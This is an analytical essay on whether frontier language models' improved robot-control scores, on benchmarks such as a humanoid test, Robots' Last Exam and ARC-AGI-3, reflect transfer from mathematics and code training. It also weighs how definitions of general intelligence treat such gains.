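GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks on four tasks: playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. If full marks mean ten completed attempts out of ten, those tasks account for 40 of the 61, and Astra completed 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

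Grasping was the main weakness. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. This is a sensible way to compensate for a weak grip and shows some ability to adapt a plan to the robot's body, but it wouldn't work for a small object such as a fork.

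All nine models got full marks on the warehouse walk. This matches commercial robotics, where Epoch AI finds that navigation is already in use while most object-handling tasks remain largely in the laboratory. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis made a dish breakable and told the models it was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

### General ability and the order of the models

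If skills in mathematics, code and other mental tasks transferred strongly to robots, models that score higher on general tests would tend to score higher on the humanoid test too. Artificial Analysis also publishes a general Intelligence Index and a Coding Agent Index, which allow a rough comparison.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, September | 53 | 53 |
| Coding Agent Index, September | 62 | 62 |
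| Humanoid test, November | 46.1 | 29.1 |

The two models tie on both indices but are 17 points apart on the robot. The pattern is similar for their successors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the general index at its highest setting, and the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. On the humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 13.5 points. Among the top models, the general index is therefore a poor guide to how they rank on the robot.

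However, in all four families with two entries in the table, the newer model did better, by between 0.7 points (Gemini 4) and 28.4 points (Fable). Newer models usually do better on general tests too, so the two kinds of score would probably rise together over a longer period. This would not necessarily mean that one caused the other, because successive releases differ in many other ways.

Nine models are too few to settle the question either way. With nine, the correlation between two rankings has to reach about 0.7 (1 means identical order) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These nine also come from only three companies, and models in the same family share much of their training, so they provide less information than nine unrelated models would. Where models tie on the general index, there is no order to compare. A useful study would need many more models, including weak ones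 and models trained mainly for mathematics or mainly for images.

### Complete jobs in Robots' Last Exam

Robots' Last Exam, whose first results came out on 28 November, produced a different winner. It tests whole workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. Its developers chose the jobs from O*NET, the American classification of occupations. Preparing a drink, for example, means fetching the right items, operating the equipment and finishing the product, and an early mistake can make the later steps impossible.

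The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports results for nine models on 16 workflows in two modes. In Agent Mode, a model controls free-floating grippers and a camera it can move anywhere. In Embodied Mode, it controls a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot whose body limits how it can move.

| Workflows completed, out of 16 | Floating grippers | Robot body |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 0 |
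| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 | 0 |

None of the other six models completed a workflow in the robot body either.

This comparison comes closer than most robot tests to separating planning from physical control. The workflows are the same in both modes, so the order of the steps shouldn't change much. Fable 5.2 planned well enough to finish five workflows when nothing limited where its grippers could go, but it finished none when the arms were attached to a body. With a body, the robot has limited reach, its arms can get in each other's way, and it can't look from wherever it likes. Some of these are planning problems too, because a robot may have to decide where to stand before it can pick anything up, but written puzzles don't usually include problems of this kind.

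Even with floating grippers, the best model failed at 11 of 16 workflows. Accumulated errors can explain much of this. On 80 isolated tasks, each starting from a prepared scene, Fable 5.2 did best, completing 46 (57.5%). If stages were independent and mistakes couldn't be recovered from, a model with that success rate at each stage would complete a five-stage workflow about 6% of the time, or one time in 16. This is only an illustration, since real workflows vary in length.

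Fable 5.2 outperforms GPT-6.2 Astra here, but GPT-6.2 Astra did better on the humanoid test. A difference of four workflows is too small to establish which model is better, and the tests use different robot bodies and interfaces.

A score of zero is also limited evidence. A model with a 17% chance of finishing each workflow would still fail all 16 about 5% of the time. Such a high rate is less likely given that all nine models failed, but a test on which every model scores zero can't rank them or show gradual progress.

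### What caused the jump

Success on RoboDojo rose from under 1% with GPT-5.5 to over 22% with GPT-6 Astra. Four kinds of training could have contributed to this increase: mathematics and code, images and 3D scenes, operating computers, and robot data that OpenAI has not disclosed.

Mathematics and code are unlikely to explain all of it. Astra and Fable 5.1 have level scores on the Coding Agent Index but very different scores on the humanoid test, even though the models direct that robot by writing code. Programming skill, at least as the index measures it, therefore can't account for the difference, but it could still be necessary. A model that couldn't write a working program would fail the humanoid test, and training in mathematics and code may have taught the model habits that became useful only once it could see well enough to apply them.

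Better handling of images and three-dimensional space would account for more. OpenAI demonstrated Astra's 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and according to Understanding Robots, this apparent advance in spatial reasoning led people to wonder about robots. To put a block in a bowl, a model has to work out from flat images where both are and how far the gripper must move. Perceptual aids produced some of the largest gains in Anthropic's July tests, so a model that needs fewer of them should do better. But the demonstrations don't show how Astra acquired its ability, since building a 3D model of a car transmission also draws on geometry and code.

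Computer use is similar in structure to robot control. In both, the model looks at an image, chooses where to click or move the gripper, and looks at the result before choosing again. Practice of this kind would teach a model to wait for the result of an action, a habit that training on mathematics can weaken. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels in one harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results fit the idea that Astra has become better at acting step by step, but neither test includes physical problems such as an object slipping out of a gripper.

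Training on robot data is the hardest explanation for outsiders to check. OpenAI has merged its robotics team into general research, which could mean that the company now expects general training to produce robot skills, or that it now includes robot data in general training. Understanding Robots argues that many of the tasks people tried with Astra almost certainly weren't in its training data. Astra is therefore unlikely to have memorized those tasks, but recordings of other robots doing other things could still have helped.

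Astra's weaknesses are slight evidence that OpenAI did not train it heavily on robot movements. Demonstrations on robots should help most with contact and exact movement, where DM0.5 is strong and Astra did worst. With heavy training of this kind, Astra would probably have scored above 4% on precision tasks. The same pattern could still have resulted from training on a modest amount of robot data, or on video of robots without the commands that moved them.

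Anthropic attributes its models' progress in robotics to general scaling rather than a concentrated effort on robots. If that is right, and the same holds at OpenAI, robot skills can improve considerably as a by-product. But "scaling" covers all the other candidate explanations, including more mathematics, more images and more practice with computers, so this account does little to show which of them caused the progress.

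### What roboticists make of it

Researchers disagree more about what will eventually control robots than about what Astra can do now. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that the model was "not very useful" at present, but that its abilities had shocked people. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks it is entirely possible that one large model will both reason well and produce good movements. Isola expects that the remaining problems of delay and reliability can be overcome.

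Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, does not think Astra will take over robotics. It pauses for seconds between movements and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on the robot, so a robot that relied on it would need a small local model for when the internet connection failed. Faster chips and better harnesses would help with the pauses, as the bottle experiment shows, but not with a lost connection, which could be dangerous if the robot were carrying a pan of hot water.

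The makers of specialised models think that robot data can also produce general skill. Generalist's GEN-1.5, which can copy a task from a single human demonstration, removed a piece of paper from a bowl without being told to. Pete Florence, the company's chief executive, said that people in the field had long worried that all the generalisation came from the language model and that robot training added only a thin layer. He thinks the new results answer that worry. His company sells this approach, and outsiders have not evaluated its models systematically. But if physical data does produce general skill by itself, a robot's sensible behaviour is not proof that anything transferred from text.

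Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. Acrobatics look hard but may be comparatively easy for a robot, whereas picking up a can of Coke is very difficult despite looking easy. According to the article, the remaining obstacles will probably take many years to overcome, perhaps decades.

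The two kinds of model may also continue to work together. General models can already help to build simulated environments and produce training data for specialised ones. Understanding Robots expects this to speed up the field whether or not general models ever control robots directly. Galbot's experiments use both kinds to control a robot, with Astra choosing the target and a small policy closing the gripper.

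## Whether such transfer counts as progress towards general intelligence

Suppose that someone runs the missing experiment, and a copy of a model trained on mathematics and code loads dishwashers better than an untouched copy. Many people would call that a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. The argument for calling it that has three premises:

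1. General intelligence is competence, or efficient learning, across tasks that a system was not trained for.
2. Training on mathematics and code makes a model better at embodied planning.
3. The gain comes from that training, and not from overlap between training and test, from other data added at the same time, or from the model's size.

Even if all three hold, they do not establish the argument's conclusion that the gain is progress in general intelligence. Generality concerns the whole range of tasks, and a gain on chores could come with a loss elsewhere. After mathematics training, one Qwen model became better at planning in text but worse at issuing commands to software. Whether such a model is more general overall depends on how much each task counts, and definitions of general intelligence differ on that.

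### What the definitions measure

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). For them, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one of the computable environments in the set $E$, and $V$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe than another has about a thousandth of its weight. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a practical test for it.

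The formula treats a robot's camera images and joint torques as observations and actions, just as it treats a chatbot's prompts and replies. Better household planning therefore raises the score, but only slightly, because environments that take more bits to describe get less weight, and a kitchen takes a great many. The score does not depend on how the agent acquired its skill, so a planning gain from training on algebra counts as much as an equal gain from training on a million recorded chores.

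François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzles, thinks the source of a skill matters a great deal. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, sums up his objection to ordinary benchmarks: with enough training data, a developer can buy skill at a test without giving the model any general ability to reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The core of his measure is a ratio, which he averages over many tasks:

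$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. If two robots start with equal knowledge and learn to load a dishwasher equally well, one from 10 attempts and the other from 10,000 demonstrations, the first is more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzles as a benchmark, similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Taken literally, that definition includes physical skills such as carpentry, although the ARC puzzles are abstract.

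Transfer from mathematics is hard to assess under this definition because the copy with formal training might need less practice at chores but would also start with more prior knowledge. If mathematics taught it something that chores require, such as keeping track of the state, part of the gain would be attributed to priors, and its intelligence would have risen by less than its skill.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems on performance (how well they do compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which they reach that standard). A "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and a "virtuoso" system matches the 99th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the table of levels, describes "general" as referring to a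 wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for AGI.

This scheme classifies systems as either narrow or general, which leaves little room for partial progress. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality instead. A system at the fourth level handles most areas of human cognitive work, and one at the fifth handles all of them. On this scale, a system that becomes competent at planning chores could be credited with one more area, if planning chores is cognitive work.

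*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems out of 100 against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Ten components, including knowledge, mathematics, memory and vision, are worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. The researchers left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators.

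Planning, tested with problems such as arranging a trip to three cities, is worth one point, which GPT-5 already had. Physical understanding appears mainly under visual reasoning, which is worth two points and on which GPT-5 scored zero. In one example, the model must identify the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. A model could therefore plan chores flawlessly from a written description without scoring higher than GPT-5. Improvement in mathematics itself adds far more, as GPT-4 scored 4 of the 10 points for mathematics and GPT-5 scored all 10.

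A newer framework from Google DeepMind, which Legg and Morris helped to write, covers physical abilities more fully. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties and propose comparing a system with a sample of adults on each. They class motor control, including control of a robot, under generating output, alongside speech and computer use. They put planning under executive functions, because a system can plan an action well but carry it out badly.

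How much a robot result counts as progress towards general intelligence depends on the definition of general intelligence. For example, GPT-5.5 completed under 1% of RoboDojo's tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed over 22%.

| What the definition measures | How it treats Astra's gain on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| Goals achieved across all environments (Legg and Hutter) | It counts, with a very small weight |
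| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | Nobody can say without knowing what robot data OpenAI used |
| Levels of performance and generality (Morris) | It adds breadth, but AGI doesn't require it |
| A well-educated adult's mental abilities (Hendrycks) | Movement earns nothing, and the visual reasoning behind it at most 2 points |
| A profile of ten faculties (Burnell) | It counts, divided between planning, perception and motor control |

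Transfer itself matters only under Chollet's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rewording test questions to catch models that trained on them, but a model that learned to plan by practising planning would score just as well on the reworded questions. If competence is all that matters, training directly on household tasks is just as good as transfer from algebra, and at present probably more dependable.

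### Whether intelligence needs a body

Leaving out movement is defensible because a person paralysed from the neck down can be highly intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

The exclusion doesn't come from the psychological theory their score adapts, however. That theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, is a widely used map of human mental abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one version of it, including touch, the sense of one's own movement, and skilled movement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the decision to include or exclude physical tasks as a value judgement, because it rests on assumptions about which tasks are valuable. Some researchers do include physical tasks. In *Toward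 Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose five levels of "embodied AGI", modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. In May 2025 they put the field between level 1 (help with a few elementary tasks) and level 2.

The example of the paralysed person shows that intelligence doesn't require muscles, but such a person still understands the physical world. They can tell a helper to take the glass off the plate first, notice that a pot is hiding the cutlery, and foresee that a stack will fall. A sensible version of the first premise therefore excludes motor control but includes planning in a physical setting, which is also where formal training has the best chance of helping. The two points out of 100 for visual reasoning look low for this ability, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable.

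### What research on people suggests

The hope that mathematics trains the mind in general is much older than AI. For centuries, teachers defended Latin and geometry by saying they strengthened all kinds of reasoning. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a simple version of this idea in 1901. People practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it, then estimated the areas of other shapes and sizes. Their improvement carried over only partly and unevenly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements".

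Later studies disagreed about how far transfer extends. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) that researchers had often been talking about different things when they wrote of "far" transfer. They separated what a person learns from the setting in which the person uses it, and listed six ways in which that setting can differ from the original one. Their list fits models fairly well:

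| What can differ | From mathematics to a written plan | From mathematics to a chore with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Yes | Yes |
| Place | No | Yes, a room replaces a text exchange |
| Time since learning | No effect, since the network doesn't forget | No effect |
| Purpose | No, both produce an answer for a checker | Yes, someone wants the dishes done |
| Company | No | Often, since people may move things |
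| Format | No | Yes, images and movements replace text |

The best controlled evidence is one Qwen model's gain on the BoxNet puzzles, which involved a change in only one of the six, whereas a chore with a robot can involve changes in five. Even if the BoxNet gain is real, it is therefore weak support for the claim that formal training improves embodied planning.

Experiments on people may be a poor guide to models. The people in 1901 practised a single kind of judgement, whereas a model trains on tens of thousands of varied problems, and its earlier training text already covers kitchens. That is a reason to test transfer in models directly rather than rely on the history of psychology. But the results from models don't yet support a more hopeful view, because training on the same mathematics improved Qwen's planning in text and made Google's Gemma worse at it.

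### Overlap and transfer

Thorndike and Woodworth's conclusion is a problem for the third premise. If all transfer works through shared elements, ruling out overlap also rules out transfer, so the premise has to mean something narrower.

Two tasks can overlap in content, such as the same problems or answer format, or in method, such as keeping track of what has changed. Overlap in content can raise a score without improving planning. The argument for transfer depends on overlap in method, which matters more when more tasks share the method. A trick that works on two puzzles is a narrow skill, but keeping track of what has changed is useful in proofs, programs, chores and travel plans, so a model that gets better at it has become more general.

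Mystery Blocksworld shows how to distinguish a planning method from knowledge of familiar content, because it keeps the method and removes the content. A similar test for chores would use invented objects with unfamiliar rules, so that the model couldn't rely on what it has read about real objects such as plates.

A gain can also have a broader cause than the premise assumes. When researchers trained copies of one small model on mathematics, code and games, training on games helped with varied puzzles about as much as training on mathematics did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from almost any kind of reinforcement learning, perhaps because the model learns to finish its answers. To attribute a gain on chores to mathematics in particular, researchers would need a third copy of the model that received the same amount of training on an unrelated subject.

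### A common factor without transfer

Evidence that doesn't involve retraining also seems to support the argument. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which may reflect a single general ability. If so, improvement in mathematics might mean that this ability has improved, in which case planning would improve too.

Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern among people in 1904. One statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores, according to Krakauer, who applied the same analysis to language models by treating each model as a test-taker. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The psychologists Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66% in a sample of 591 models.

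A factor of this kind can arise without any transfer. Suppose that training on mathematics does nothing for any other test, but that larger models are better at everything because they have had more data of every kind. Their scores would then follow

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j s_i + e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on test $j$, $s_i$ is the model's scale, $\lambda_j$ is how closely the test follows scale, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, with no connection between tests. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their values of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 for all five tests, every correlation is 0.81, and the common factor accounts for $(1 + 4 \times 0.81)/5$, or about 85%, of the variation. No skill has transferred to anything, yet the result looks much like the one for real models.

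Release order also makes the scores rise together, because later models tend to do better on every test. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining 77% isn't a measure of transfer either, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, they learn from overlapping text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. None of the five tests involves a robot, so even if one factor explained all the variation in their scores, it might not extend to robot skill.

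Psychologists have argued about the general factor in human intelligence for similar reasons. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if each draws on many small abilities and these abilities overlap between tests, even if no general ability exists. His explanation resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's account of transfer. On both views, "general" ability could be a large number of specific elements that many tasks use.

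Models also show signs of specialisation. In a similar analysis of benchmark scores in 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found one dominant component and a smaller one. Models scored high on the smaller component if they were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and images, as Anthropic's Claude models were. Burnham left open whether the dominant component meant that skills generalise well or that developers were trying to raise scores on every benchmark at once. The smaller component matters for robots because it suggests that a model's skill at acting can differ from its skill at mathematics.

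Krakauer reports a sharper separation. After he removed the common factor from the scores, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which he interprets as evidence of underlying specialised abilities. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, which by itself puts the average correlation close to −0.25. Individual pairs can still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53). These groupings are tentative, though, because the analysis included only 19 models.

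The common factor therefore can't replace an experiment. If larger models are better at both algebra and chores, that gives a developer no reason to expect that training a model on more algebra will make it better at chores.

### Four test cases

A hypothetical model that can't move might look at a kitchen and always tell a helper the right next step. Under most definitions of general intelligence, its inability to move would hardly count against it. If its planning ability came from training on mathematics, that transfer would count as progress towards general intelligence. SayCan came close to this case on its drawer requests, where every plan was correct but most attempts to carry them out failed.

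This case has two limits. First, a classical planner such as Scorpion Maidu also plans well and can't move, but nobody considers it generally intelligent, because a person has to write out every problem for it in a formal language. The imagined model is a better candidate because it works out the problem from what it sees. Second, the model must understand what a body can do. A planner that ignores limits on reach and viewpoint is failing at planning, even if someone else does the moving. Those limits may have contributed to the failures in Robots' Last Exam.

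A dexterous robot that can't plan is the opposite case. It reliably inserts tubes into racks but tries to lift a plate while a glass is standing on it. By this argument, the robot earns no credit because its planning has not improved, and Hendrycks and colleagues would award no points for its grip. Someone impressed by Moravec's paradox might reply that this is prejudice in favour of whatever people find difficult, and that gripping a wet glass may be a greater achievement than planning. Perhaps it is, but it could still be a narrow achievement.

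Whether a robot's new skills count as progress towards general intelligence depends on how it learns them. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A robot that can copy a new job after seeing it once, as Generalist says its GEN-1.5 can, would therefore count as progress, but one that needs thousands of demonstrations for each new object would not, because its skill comes from the amount of data. Progress of this kind would come from physical data rather than mathematics, so robots could become more generally intelligent even if formal training never transferred to them.

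A model that writes its own controller is harder to judge. Anthropic's tests included several, and many of them balanced a pendulum with a short program. The model deserves credit for designing the program, even if the program does the balancing, just as an engineer deserves credit for designing a thermostat that adjusts the heating without her. If the pole bends and the program no longer works, the model shows further ability only if it notices and writes a better one.

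Whether such transfer counts as progress also depends heavily on whether the model is recalling an answer or working one out. An unfamiliar game tests this better than a pendulum, whose rule is in many textbooks. In an experiment described by ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code while it played games it had never seen. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. A robot that built and tested a model of its own arm in this way would be learning in a strong sense, though its skill might still be mainly in programming.

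Finally, a model may succeed only with a purpose-built harness. Burnell and colleagues think that evaluators should test the whole system, because developers rarely disclose its parts and separating them may be impossible. They admit the odd consequence that a model counts as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They say that people compared with the model should at least have the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of workarounds that hide a weakness, such as giving a model a huge amount of text to read in place of a lasting memory. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition doesn't settle whether performance that depends on a person's prompting is enough.

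It is useful to distinguish a harness that helps with any task from one that contains part of the answer. On Chollet's approach, the engineers' knowledge of the task counts as part of the system's priors, so a system earns less credit for standing bottles upright if its harness contains detailed advice about bottles. One can test for this by keeping the harness fixed and changing the task. Robocurve's improved controls for the bottle task ought to help with other objects too, but the experiment covered only that task. The case for generality is weaker for CaP-Agent0, because its function library came from the same tasks used to test it.

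### The claim that GPT-6 Astra began the AGI era

These questions stopped being hypothetical when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

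OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". That wording doesn't exclude physical work, and cooks, cleaners, builders and nurses are paid to do a great deal of it. Brockman seems to have had a narrower definition in mind. Earlier in the year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quoted him describing AGI as an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. A robot's inability to load a dishwasher is a serious shortcoming under the charter's definition but irrelevant under Brockman's.

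Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared on 6 September that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus thought OpenAI's Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The list is a proposal, not an accepted standard, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Neither man is neutral, since Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and Marcus has criticised language models for years.

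Much of the dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so that it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. This comes close to testing Chollet's definition directly. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

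| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, the best in each column. The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. Raising the effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness, while changing the harness with no reasoning effort added 61.5.

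Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that rival developers can't use the harness behind the higher score. It also reports that the score rose from 98.6% in a draft announcement to 99.9%, and that two Stanford researchers saw such changes as signs of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best result. The table lists both figures, for different levels of effort, so in this case the company may simply have switched to its best setting. OpenAI states that its scores are the maximum at any effort level and that its harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

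The higher score holds up fairly well under the test for purpose-built harnesses, because the adapter contains nothing about the games' rules and human players also remember what they were just thinking. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize publishes both scores but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra still fell well short.

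ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite its nearly perfect score, having said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal, whereas in a kitchen the same action can have different results and goals can change. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This is strong evidence of efficient learning, but the baseline was the median among members of the public who finished each level, not the best player.

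Astra's other scores complicate the idea of a single general ability. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra scored far higher, even if one uses its Standard score. But on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that OpenAI used at launch, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If a single ability determined performance on both, Astra's index score should have risen by more than 0.3 points. Astra seems to have become much better at learning from its own actions without improving much on the index's broad mix of tests. It is unclear how much of that ability came from formal training, as it is for Astra's skill with robots.
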